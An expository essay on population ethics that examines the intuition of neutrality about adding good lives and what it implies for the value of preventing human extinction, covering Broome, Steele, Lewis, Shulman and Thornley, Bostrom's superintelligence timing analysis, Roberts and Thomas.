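# The intuition of neutrality and the value of preventing human extinction

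## Neutrality about new lives and the argument from astronomical stakes

The intuition of neutrality is the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. It belongs to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the idea its best-known wording in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The most influential argument for treating the prevention of human extinction as an overwhelming moral priority relies on the value of all the good future lives that extinction would prevent. If new lives are neutral, it is not clear that this value exists.

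The name "intuition of neutrality" comes from John Broome. Broome (2005) formulates it in *Should We Value Population?* as the view that if two worlds are alike except that one has an extra person, neither is better than the other. The condition that the worlds are otherwise alike sets aside her effects on others, such as the joy she brings her parents or the resources she uses, which count in the ordinary way. Broome thinks most of us reason like this without noticing. For example, when a government makes roads safer, the people it saves have children, who have children in turn, and the total wellbeing of these descendants far exceeds that of the people saved. Yet economists who put a value on road safety leave the descendants out. A shortage of resources does not explain the omission, since existing people use resources too, and we work hard to keep them alive.

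Almost everyone thinks it is bad to add a person whose life is full of suffering, and some people think it is good to add one whose life is superb. Broome therefore describes neutrality as applying only within a certain range of lifetime wellbeing, which he calls the neutral range. The natural lower edge of this range is zero, the level of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and there may be no upper edge.

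The intuition of neutrality is easy to confuse with nearby views such as the Asymmetry. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) defines the Asymmetry as the view that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but are not required to create good ones. This view is about what we ought to do, whereas Broome's is about which outcomes are better. One can accept the Asymmetry and reject neutrality by holding that a happy child would make the world better but that nobody has a duty to have one.

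Person-affecting views also differ from neutrality. They hold that welfare matters only, or mainly, as it affects people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. The presentist version counts only people who exist at the time of the decision, so a presentist gives no weight to a leak of nuclear waste in the year 2300, even if the same people will be living beside it whatever we choose. Neutrality does not imply this. It also allows us to care how well a merely possible person would fare. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with a better one. The child's existence depends on their choice, so a strict person-affecting view gives her welfare no weight. A believer in neutrality can still say that the better life is the better outcome.

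### The argument and its premises

The main rival to neutrality is the total view, which ranks one world above another if and only if it has the greater sum of welfare, counting every person who does or ever will exist there (Roberts 2016, *Modal Ethics Part II*). Many people who hold this view are drawn to longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define roughly as the view that making the far future go better is among the most important moral tasks we now face. Much longtermist writing concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a permanent collapse into misery.

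The argument from astronomical stakes has its standard statement in Greaves and MacAskill (2021), *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, and an older source in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste". It can be set out in four premises:

Premise 1: If humanity avoids extinction, the future could contain a vast number of good lives.

Premise 2: Each additional good life makes the world better.

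Premise 3: People alive today can lower the probability of extinction, at least slightly.

Premise 4: We should compare our options by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

Conclusion: Lowering the probability of extinction, even very slightly, is worth more than almost anything else we could do.

Estimates for the first premise vary enormously. In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, Karnofsky lists possible numbers of lives at stake: the 8 billion people alive today, the 80 billion who will live over the next ten generations, or 625 quadrillion, one published estimate of how many people could ever be born. It is also uncertain whether these lives would be good. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that Derek Parfit, who did most to shape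 this field, said only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

Suppose the future could hold 10^20 good lives, and some project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, or 10^-9. The expected number of additional good lives is 10^20 × 10^-9 = 10^11, or a hundred billion, which is more than twelve times the number of people now alive. On the total view, if the lives are of roughly equal quality, this tiny reduction in risk is worth more than creating the whole present population over again. The conclusion holds even if the project is very unlikely to make a difference, because the number of possible future lives is so large.

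Someone who believes in neutrality can accept the first, third and fourth premises without reservation. How many people could live, and whether we can reduce the risk, are questions of fact. Premise 4 tells us how to combine values with probabilities and is silent about which things have value. Only the second premise has to go. Without it, a hundred billion expected lives are no longer a hundred billion units of good, and the calculation has nothing to multiply. (The deaths of people who already exist still count, but a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk averts about eight of those in expectation.)

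Kieran Setiya's *The New Moral Mathematics* (2022) uses neutrality in this way against *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's 2022 defence of longtermism. Setiya works with smaller numbers. If humanity lasts another million years at a tenth of its present size, 8 trillion more people will live, and a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction is worth 8 million expected lives. A longtermist who counts this way should prefer that reduction to saving a million people today. But Setiya replies that if neutrality is right, "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake", and we should care about how well people's lives go, not about how many good lives there will be.

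The argument from astronomical stakes can also be challenged without appealing to neutrality. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) grants the total view for the sake of argument but disputes the inference that reducing risk now is hugely valuable because the possible future is vast. If humanity faces a constant 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, the expected value of its whole future is only four times that of one century. Cutting this century's risk by some fraction is then worth just that fraction of a century's value, because later risks remain. The usual reply is that risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, but Thorstad argues that this hypothesis lacks good support.

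Another doubt is whether extinction is special among catastrophes. Gustav Alexandrie, describing joint work with Maya Eden in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), points out that a disaster which killed 10 per cent of humanity and left every later generation 10 per cent smaller would prevent as many future lives per person killed as extinction would. Extinction prevents more future lives per person killed only if populations at least partly recover from lesser disasters, and the fertility models that Alexandrie and Eden examined do not guarantee this recovery.

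### What people think about extinction

Setiya also appeals to common opinion. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the second and third outcomes is by far the greater, because only the third rules out all future generations. Setiya thinks many people would see a greater difference between the first and second.

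Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a set of studies with about 2,500 British and American participants. They asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most participants ranked extinction as the worst. But in the basic version of the main study, only about 23 per cent thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second, so to this extent Setiya was right about most people.

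It does not follow that most people believe in neutrality. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to a little under half, and it reached about 77 per cent when the researchers told participants that survivors would go on to a future better than today's in every way. Someone who firmly believes in neutrality should not be swayed by how good the missing lives would have been. The researchers' explanation is that people focus on the immediate deaths and do not think about the long run unless something prompts them to. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary opinion contains a settled neutrality about new lives, even if describing a utopia may push people towards an answer. Broome had already observed in *Climate Change and Population Ethics* that extinction is merely an extreme decrease in population,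 which is not bad according to the intuition of neutrality, yet many people attracted to that intuition also think extinction would be very bad.

### What "neither better nor worse" can mean

If common opinion pulls both ways, neutrality has to stand on its merits as a theory, and here the trouble begins with its central phrase. The obvious reading is that a world with the extra person and a world without her are equally good. A small example, from a handout by the philosopher Katie Steele, rules this out. Each number gives one person's lifetime welfare, and a dash means that the person never exists:

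A = (2, 3, –)

B = (2, 3, 4)

C = (2, 3, 5)

B and C each add the same third person to A, at different welfare levels within the neutral range. If adding her leaves the world exactly as good, then B and C are both as good as A, and so as good as each other. But C is better than B, because the same three people exist in both, the third is better off in C, and nobody is worse off. Adding a person could therefore leave the world exactly as good at one welfare level at most, but the intuition covers a range of levels.

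The remaining possibility is that A and B are incomparable (Broome says "incommensurate"), meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Philosophers already had other examples of incomparability, such as Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother in occupied France and joining the Free French forces. It is hard to believe that either option was better or that the two were precisely equal. Setiya interprets neutrality similarly, comparing the choice whether to have a child with the choice between being a philosopher and being a poet. Incomparability removes the contradiction because A can be incomparable with both B and C while C is better than B.

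Some critics think neutrality's implications are already unacceptable. In *Puzzles for Everyone*, Chappell complains that Setiya mentions no drawbacks to neutrality, even though it implies that utopia is, in prospect, no better than a barren rock. A defender can answer that utopia is neither equal to the rock nor worse than it. Broome's objection is more fundamental because it concerns people who exist either way.

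### Greediness

Consider four more worlds, which come originally from Wlodek Rabinowicz's discussion of Broome:

| World | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | – |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | – |

Levels 1 and 3 both lie in the neutral range. E is D with a neutral life added, so D is not better than E. E and F contain the same people, and F seems better because its total is 9 instead of 8 and everyone has an equal share. If D were better than F, it would also be better than E, since F is better than E. But D is not better than E, so F is not worse than D. Yet the second person loses a unit of welfare in the move from D to F, and the only other change is the addition of somebody whose existence was supposed to be neutral.

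Adding a person can cancel out a gain in the same way. Moving from G to E raises the second person from 3 to 4 and adds a third person at 1. F is better than E, so if E were better than G, F would be better than G too. But F is only G plus a neutral life, so it is not better than G. E is therefore not better than G either, even though the second person is better off.

Broome calls this greediness. Intuitively, a bad thing plus a neutral thing should be bad, but here the neutral addition cancels the loss. The effect grows with the number of people added. Climate change, Broome's main example, will kill huge numbers of people. The later paper cites an estimate of 73 deaths per 100,000 people each year by 2100 if emissions stay high, or around 7 million a year. Climate change will also alter the size of the population, and this change will persist through every later generation. If such changes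 are neutral, we should expect them to cancel the badness of the killing, and we would have to conclude that climate change is probably not bad. Broome finds this absurd and gives up the intuition, at least as a claim about goodness. Part of it may survive as a claim about responsibility, since a couple might make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong by not having one.

### Rabinowicz's defence

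Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, thinks the greediness objection confuses two senses of "neutral". In the stronger sense, adding a thing leaves the value of the world unchanged, so it should not cancel other gains or losses. In the weaker sense, which Broome used when he first introduced the intuition, adding it makes the world neither better nor worse. An addition that is neutral in this weaker sense can make the new world incomparable with the old one rather than equal in value, so there is no reason to expect it to leave other gains and losses intact.

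Broome's own theory has much the same feature. It has a single neutral level, and each life contributes the amount by which its welfare exceeds that level, but it is indeterminate exactly where the level lies. Suppose that in one world two people have lives at 30 and 40, and in a second world both are at 3 and a hundred others also exist at 3. If the neutral level is 1, the first world scores 29 + 39 = 68 and the second 102 × 2 = 204. If it is 3, the scores are 64 and 0. So it is indeterminate which world is better, although the original two people lose almost everything in the second. Rabinowicz asks why this should be more credible than incomparability. Broome's reply is that the vague level was never meant as an account of neutrality, so its greediness should not be surprising. That seems fair, but it does not restore the confident verdict that climate change is bad.

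One of Broome's two further objections is that incomparability looks ad hoc here. Sartre's student faced a clash between different values, but there is no such clash when two worlds differ only by one extra life. Rabinowicz answers with a theory of value on which one outcome is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and two outcomes are incomparable if opposite preferences are both permissible. One person may welcome a new life only if its welfare exceeds some threshold *w*, another may set the threshold higher, and neither need be mistaken. With threshold *w*, world D scores 7 − 2*w* and world F scores 9 − 3*w*, so people with a threshold below 2 will prefer F and those with a threshold above 2 will prefer D. If thresholds below and above 2 are both permissible, D and F are incomparable, and no clash of values is needed to explain why.

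The other objection concerns vagueness. The upper edge of the neutral range is presumably blurred, so for some very good lives it is unclear whether adding them makes the world better, but clear that it does not make the world worse. Broome denied that unclarity could be one-sided like this. Rabinowicz borrows a counterexample from Erik Carlson, in which two philosophers are equally good in every respect except that one has greater rhetorical skill, and it is unclear whether rhetoric counts towards being a good philosopher. It is then unclear whether the more eloquent philosopher is better, but clear that the less eloquent one is not better.

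This defence seems to me to succeed in showing that neutrality is coherent.

The drawback is having to concede that changes in population do count against other values, so we cannot simply ignore them. This concession matters a great deal for extinction.

### Extinction, near-extinction and world peace

Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, applies this to Setiya's three outcomes. Setiya wanted to keep the common-sense ranking, in which world peace is better than the death of 99 per cent of people, which is better than extinction, while denying that the gap between the last two is astronomically large. Neutrality does remove that large gap, because near-extinction followed by recovery contains a great many people who would never exist if humanity went extinct, and this plausibly makes the two outcomes incomparable. But the same is true of peace, so peace and extinction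 are plausibly incomparable too. That is much harder to accept, since everyone now alive would be far better off with peace, and the people who came later would have excellent lives.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this happens. Suppose extinction leaves two present people with lives at level 1, while peace gives each of them a life at 5 and adds a hundred later people, also at 5. In a third world, with the same people as peace, the two present people are at 1 and the hundred later people are at 6. Its total is 602, against 510 for peace, so it is better than peace if we compare worlds with the same population by their totals. But it is not better than extinction, because it is the extinction world with a hundred neutral lives added. Since peace is worse than this third world, peace cannot be better than extinction either. Extinction is also not better than peace, because it is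 worse than a world where the two present people live at 5 and have no successors, and peace is that world plus neutral lives.

The argument's weak point is the claim that the third world is better than peace. Two people lose four units each so that a hundred others can gain one each, and Rabinowicz admits to a similar doubt about weighing large losses against small gains. But if the neutral range has no upper limit, we can make the later people's gains as large as we like. To block the argument, one would then have to say that no benefit to later people, however great, could make up for the loss to the two. Steele compares this resistance to rejecting Peter Singer's principle that we should save a child drowning in a pond if doing so takes only a modest sacrifice.

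Greediness also works against present people in the other direction. According to the abstract of Steele's talk, a large enough gain in the expected number of good future lives can offset an extreme deterioration in present lives, even if it cannot outweigh that deterioration. Present people would bear the same loss whether the sacrifice makes the world better, as the total view implies, or merely no worse, as neutrality implies.

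Steele has since returned to the subject in "Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives", a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, which leaves open the possibility that some version of neutrality is defensible. She advises opponents of longtermism to question its empirical assumptions, above all the assumption that our ordinary choices trade present welfare against vast numbers of future lives. Wilkinson uses several impossibility results in *How to neglect the long term* to reach a similar view, arguing that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds alone, regardless of how much we can help future people, has theoretical drawbacks. Wilkinson suspects that these are worse than the drawbacks of accepting longtermism.

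## Reasons to prevent extinction that remain if neutrality is true

Extinction would prevent future lives and kill everyone alive at the time. Someone who accepts neutrality can give those deaths their full weight, so the remaining case for preventing extinction depends largely on how many present lives a given sum of money would save. Gregory Lewis made an early estimate in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018).

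The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average age of 38, and worldwide life expectancy was 70.5. Lewis calculates that if everyone died tomorrow, they would lose 32.5 years each on average, or 247 billion life-years in total. (This is a little low, since someone who has reached 38 can expect to live past 70.5.) He assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly at 0.01 per cent a year, and that spending $1 billion in a year would cut that year's risk by a hundredth, or one in a million. A millionth of 247 billion life-years is 247,000, at a cost of about $4,000 each. Lewis's own expected figure is 330,000 life-years, or about $3,000 each. But he reports a mean of $9,200 per life-year, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

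The gap arises because Lewis's inputs are probability distributions. The proportional cut in risk, for example, runs from about 0.5 to 2 per cent. The model computes a cost per life-year for each combination of inputs and then averages those costs, which gives a higher figure than dividing the total cost by the average number of life-years saved. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to save 100,000 life-years or 560,000. The average is 330,000, which implies a cost of about $3,000 per life-year. But the two possible costs are $10,000 and about $1,800, and their average is $5,900. Someone who ranks options by expected value should use the lower figure, because it reflects how many life-years a fixed budget saves in expectation. On his own assumptions, Lewis's headline number therefore makes the case look about three times weaker than it is.

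Lewis thinks reducing the risk is a good buy even at $9,200. It is less cost-effective than the best global health charities but more cost-effective than extra healthcare spending in rich countries. He would have been suspicious if a person-affecting view had ranked it first.

### How far the estimate can move

Several commenters on Lewis's post thought he had set the risk too low or the cost of reducing it too high. One supposed a 10 per cent risk that AI kills everyone within fifty years, and that $1 billion of safety research would cut that risk by a hundredth of its size. The money would then save 8 million lives in expectation, at $125 each, compared with $3,000 to $7,000 or more for the Against Malaria Foundation. Another commenter arrived at $40 per life-year by assuming that a single payment of $1 billion would lower the risk for the whole century. This misread Lewis, who has the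 project cost $1 billion every year, but it shows how much the estimate depends on an assumption for which there is very little evidence.

On the presentist view, the same spending buys less if we wait, because some of today's people will have died, the rest will be older, and those born in the meantime do not count. In one reply, raising the average age in the model by ten years increased the cost to about $12,000. The view that counts everyone who will exist whatever we do has much the same problem. A large project changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so hardly anyone born much later would exist either way, and this view nearly coincides with presentism. The penalty for waiting could be serious, since Lewis thinks the risk is plausibly lower now than it will be later. Neutrality itself does not require this penalty, since it lets us care how long people born in 2060 will live.

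Lewis also assumes that a death is as bad as the good life it cuts off. The philosopher Jeff McMahan would discount later years because he thinks we have weaker psychological ties to our distant future selves. One respondent guessed that the discount might be about 2 per cent a year, which would reduce a loss of 32.5 years to about 24 and so change little. Epicureans think death is not bad for the person who dies, so if neutrality is true, they would have almost no reason to prevent a painless extinction, which would leave nobody behind to grieve.

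A more troubling observation, made in two of the replies, is that survival will bring some bad lives along with the good ones. If bad lives make the world worse and good lives are neutral, then extinction looks like an improvement when we consider only future people. Counting the life-years of present people does not answer this objection.

In another reply, Halstead strengthens Lewis's case by noting that work to prevent a pathogen from killing everybody will usually also help prevent one from killing 100 million people, and that the smaller disaster is far more likely. Halstead would not be surprised if this made the work ten times as valuable. The point matters more if neutrality is true. On the total view, a disaster from which humanity recovers may be trivial compared with extinction, but if only the deaths count, killing half of humanity is roughly half as bad as killing all of it.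 Neutrality is therefore a reason to focus on large catastrophes in general rather than on extinction alone.

### What governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley ask how much the United States should pay, under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, to avert a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

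Shulman and Thornley take their risk figures for the next hundred years from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent. This is 1.85 per cent per decade. More recent forecasts from the website Metaculus, which Shulman and Thornley cite as of 2025, are also far from negligible. The forecasts are 11 per cent for a thermonuclear war before 2070, and 7.6 per cent for an engineered pathogen that reduces the population by a tenth or more within five years, before 2100. However, Ord's figures for AI and pandemics measure existential catastrophe, which need not involve mass death, whereas Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as killing at least 5 billion people.

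Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. It would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and, they think, lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, the programme would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a statistical life, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, is $7 million. The benefit is therefore $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 per cent. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit is still $517 billion if only they are counted.

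The two estimates nearly agree about the cost of saving a life, although this result looks much stronger than Lewis's. Counting the whole world, the programme saves at least 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 per life. Lewis's 330,000 life-years for $1 billion amount to about 10,000 lives, at $100,000 each. Neither is close to as cost-effective as a charity that can save a life for several thousand dollars. The programme passes the American government's test because that government is willing to pay $7 million to save an American.

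The result depends mostly on the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement, not a measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine a great many worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would lower the cost to $16,000 per life. On their most cautious assumptions, though, which value a year of healthy life at $100,000 instead of using the value of a statistical life, the benefit to all Americans is $412 billion. The four-fifths that goes to living Americans is about $330 billion, less than the programme might cost.

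The pandemic measures have firmer support. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic part of the programme would cost. Pandemics of this size have happened about once a century, so Halstead's point is enough to justify the measures without estimating the probability of an unprecedented event.

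In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) reaches still larger sums for AI alone. He models a selfish person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. At the best division, the ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, the risk itself, and the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1 per cent and 180, this ratio is 1.8 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with varying inputs, the best spending level averaged 8.1 per cent of national income but was zero in a third of them, typically where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Like Shulman and Thornley, Jones uses the high values that rich countries put on their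 citizens' lives.

Some precautions do depend on the value of future lives. Shulman and Thornley mention refuges that would help civilisation recover from a disaster but do little for people alive today. If neutrality is true, it is hard to see why anyone should pay much for them unless present people want humanity to continue.

### When present people gain from the risk

Concern for living people can also favour accepting a risk of extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), whose "Astronomical Waste" helped found the case for longtermism, considers only the interests of people who exist now. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die within a few decades anyway.

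Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. That risk is about 0.07 per cent a year, so life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching it now carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then launching gives a longer expected life than never launching if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

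which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. At a 95 per cent risk of extinction, for example, a person could still expect 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 more years on average. The threshold depends heavily on the assumed gain. If life expectancy rises only to 60 years, the condition becomes (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit is one third.

The launch could also be delayed while safety research lowers the risk, so Bostrom asks how long present people should want to wait. About one in forty of them die during each year of waiting and miss the benefits, so delay is worthwhile only while the risk is falling fast enough to make up for this. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk each year, his formula gives a wait of just under nine years, after which the risk is still about 32 per cent. Over most of the range he examines, the best delay is a few years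 at most. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and research lowers it at a moderate pace. If the risk is extremely high and research barely lowers it, never launching can be the best option in his model.

Bostrom's refinements change these results but don't overturn them. Discounting later years generally lengthens the wait, but can shorten it if life after the launch would be much better than life now. Giving extra weight to the worst-off also shortens the wait, because the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait.

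He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and he leaves the impersonal perspective, which also counts possible future generations, for later work. The answer could be very different from that perspective. His earlier work indicates that even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk, because the 8 billion people who would die during the delay are few compared with an astronomical number of future lives.

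In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström dismisses the disclaimer that the paper considers only existing people as "a kind of deniability clause", which lets Bostrom advance a reckless conclusion and then disown it as a mere calculation. This complaint is about how others may use the paper and doesn't affect its arithmetic. His stronger objection is about preferences. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to a thousand, and that many of them, like him, care about future generations. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may have such preferences, but his models leave them out. A view that takes existing people seriously should presumably give some weight to what they want, including their wish for humanity to outlive them. Häggström also argues that nobody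 should take such a gamble without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

Neutrality also does not commit anyone to Bostrom's evaluative standard, which ignores merely possible people. Because neutrality is greedy, differences in who comes to exist later can prevent us from concluding that an outcome is better because present people live longer. This does not show that launching would be wrong.

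### Humanity's value and the losses of people who never exist

The wish for humanity to continue may be more than a preference. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two possible reasons for ensuring our long-term survival. One is the familiar reason to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the appropriate response to this value is to try to sustain humanity.

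The second reason is that humanity's survival may matter for its own sake, even if each new life adds no value. Someone who values a language for its own sake has reason to keep it from dying out, but need not want as many speakers as possible. Similarly, one can be indifferent to whether there are 8 or 9 billion people in 2100 and still think it matters that there are some. This reason does not grow stronger with the number of future people, so it does not make the stakes of extinction astronomical, and it leaves open how much the present generation should sacrifice to prevent it.

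Frick's proposal that humanity has final value might also help to answer Steele's argument that peace is not better than extinction. If the proposal is right, a world with successors contains humanity's survival as a good in addition to the neutral lives. But greediness is a problem here too, since the successors' lives might cancel the value of humanity's survival. Frick discusses greediness in the same article, and he needs an answer to it if his proposal is to support the claim that survival is better. The claim that we have a moral reason to sustain humanity may be easier to defend, since it need not depend on a ranking of outcomes.

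In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Melinda Roberts (2025) doubts that extinction is bad in itself. She responds to McMahan, who holds that human extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. McMahan argues that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, that they matter even in outcomes where they never exist, and that coming into existence with a good life is a benefit. Roberts accepts all three claims but argues that his conclusion does not follow, because a person can matter without all of her losses mattering. Her "loss distinction thesis" holds that a person's loss in a possible future counts against that future only if she exists there. The loss suffered by a child who lives in avoidable misery therefore counts, while a happy child who is never conceived may miss out on something, but her loss does not count against the future in which she never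 exists.

Roberts combines this with what she calls restricted neutrality. On this view, adding happy people leaves the world exactly as good as before, other things equal, provided that no available alternative would have been better still for them. This avoids the contradiction in the simple version of equal goodness. If a new person could live at level 4 or level 5, only her life at 5 meets the condition, so the view does not imply that the worlds in which she lives at 4 and at 5 are both as good as the world without her. The drawback is that the ranking of two worlds depends on what else was possible. Adding someone at level 4 is neutral if that is the best life she could have had, but can make the world worse if she could have lived at level 5.

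Jonathan Glover imagines a pill that makes people infertile. If everyone takes it, each living person has a wellbeing of 10 and there are no further generations. If many refuse, living people have a wellbeing of 8 and a great many later people have a wellbeing of 10. McMahan thinks that taking the pill makes things worse. Roberts holds that one outcome can be worse than another only if someone who exists in it is worse off than they could have been. Nobody is worse off in this way if everyone takes the pill, so on Roberts's view that outcome is not worse. Extinction by war or disease would still be terrible, because its victims would lose years of life.

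Roberts argues that the loss distinction thesis is credible and that McMahan cannot simply assume it is false, but she has not proved it. She also points to a drawback of the view that extinction is the worst outcome, which is that extinction then seems bad even in cases where survival would make life much worse for many people. If humanity has final value, the people in Glover's example have a reason to refuse the pill that has nothing to do with the losses of those who would never live.

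## Thomas's theories of the Asymmetry under uncertainty

At most, we can make extinction somewhat less likely, often by making people alive now worse off. The Asymmetry does not cover such acts, because philosophers state it for acts whose results are certain. The total view extends easily to risky acts through expected value. When Thomas wrote his working paper in 2019, he knew of no developed theory that extended the Asymmetry to them.

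### Why minimising harm fails

In a talk, Thomas explained the usual motivation for the Asymmetry. If we create someone with a bad life, that person is our victim and has a complaint against us. If we don't create someone who would have been happy, there is no victim to complain.

The simplest theory, which the philosopher Michael McDermott proposed in 1982, quantifies this idea. The harm an option does to a person is how much better off she could have been under the available option that is best for her, with non-existence counting as zero. For each option, we add up the harms to everyone who would exist under it, and we choose the option with the smallest total.

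Now suppose we can create three people, Eve, Cain and Abel, at levels 10, 10 and –1. Creating them harms Abel by one unit, whereas creating nobody harms no one, so the theory forbids creating them. The good lives of Eve and Cain make no difference. Since any long future will contain some bad lives, the theory favours extinction.

The problem is worse under risk. Suppose Eve will have a life at 100 if a coin lands heads or tails, and a life at –1 in the extremely unlikely event that it lands on its edge. A rule of minimising expected harm forbids creating her, because creating her has a tiny expected harm and not creating her has none. Since any child might have a bad life, the rule implies that, other things equal, nobody should have children.

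Thomas thinks the good lives of Eve and Cain can justify creating Abel but cannot require it. He borrows from the philosopher Joshua Gert the distinction between a reason's power to justify an act and its power to require one.

### From certain choices to risky ones

Thomas deals with uncertainty before saying anything about new lives. He proposes three principles for when two choices must receive the same verdict, and a small example shows how they work together. Start with a choice that involves no risk: either Adam exists alone at 10, or Adam and Eve both exist at 9. Compare it with this choice, which depends on a fair coin:

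| | First option, heads | First option, tails | Second option, heads | Second option, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | – | 9 | 9 |
| Bea | – | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Statewise supervenience requires us to treat two choices alike if, in every possible state of the world, the same number of people have the same things at stake. Whichever way the coin lands here, one person will get either 10 or 9, and another will either not exist or get 9. Adam and Eve have these same things at stake, so the two choices must receive the same verdict.

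Personwise supervenience is the principle that we should treat two choices alike if each person has the same probability of having each thing at stake. Under the first option, Ann and Bea each have an even chance of living at 10 and an even chance of never existing. It therefore makes no difference if a single coin toss decides both outcomes, so that both exist on heads and neither exists on tails.

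According to scale invariance, multiplying the number of people with identical fortunes makes no difference. Ann and Bea now share the same fate in every state, so we can leave Bea out. The choice is then only about Ann, a possible person who can have either an even chance of a life at 10 or the certainty of a life at 9. Our decision about Adam and Eve therefore also settles this choice.

Thomas proves that this works in general. Given the three principles, either a theory's verdicts on riskless choices or its verdicts on choices that affect only one person are enough to determine its verdicts on all risky choices. For example, someone who maximises total welfare when there is no risk must maximise expected total welfare when there is, while someone who minimises harm must minimise expected harm and therefore accept the verdict about the coin that might land on its edge. The theorem covers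 only acts with finitely many possible results, each with a rational probability.

Statewise supervenience is the most contestable of the three because it ignores whether people in different states are the same person. Suppose one act creates Eve at welfare level 1 if the coin lands heads, and another creates her at level 10 if it lands tails. We may seem to owe it to Eve to choose the second act. If instead the person created on heads would be Ann and the person created on tails would be Bea, there is nobody to whom we could owe this. The principle still requires the same verdict in both cases. Thomas replies that the difference may lie only in how we name people. If "Eve" means a couple's first child, who would be Ann on heads and Bea on tails, both descriptions fit the same facts. Anyone who rejects the principle must then explain which way of naming possible people is right.

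### Offsetting

To say what we should do when there is no risk, Thomas mainly uses a relation he calls offsetting. One consideration offsets another if it can weaken or cancel the other but cannot outweigh it. Suppose a reason of strength 5 favours an option. An offsetting consideration of strength 3 against the option reduces the reason's strength to 2. One of strength 8 reduces it to zero, rather than leaving a reason of strength 3 against the option. If the consideration also favours the option, the reason's strength stays at 5.

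The theories also distinguish necessary people, who exist under both of two options, from contingent people, who exist under only one. For an option *x*, let Nec(*x*) be the total welfare of necessary people, Good(*x*) the total welfare of contingent people with good lives, and Bad(*x*) the total welfare of contingent people with bad lives, which is a negative number. The narrow, soft theory measures the strength of the reason to choose *x* over *y* as

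[Nec(*x*) − Nec(*y*) + Bad(*x*) − Bad(*y*)] offset by [Good(*x*) − Good(*y*)].

The narrow, hard theory moves the first difference outside the brackets:

Nec(*x*) − Nec(*y*) + {[Bad(*x*) − Bad(*y*)] offset by [Good(*x*) − Good(*y*)]}.

We ought to choose *x* if the result is positive and *y* if it is negative, and we may choose either if it is zero. When there is risk, we use expected totals instead, and a person counts as necessary in a given state if she would exist in that state under both options.

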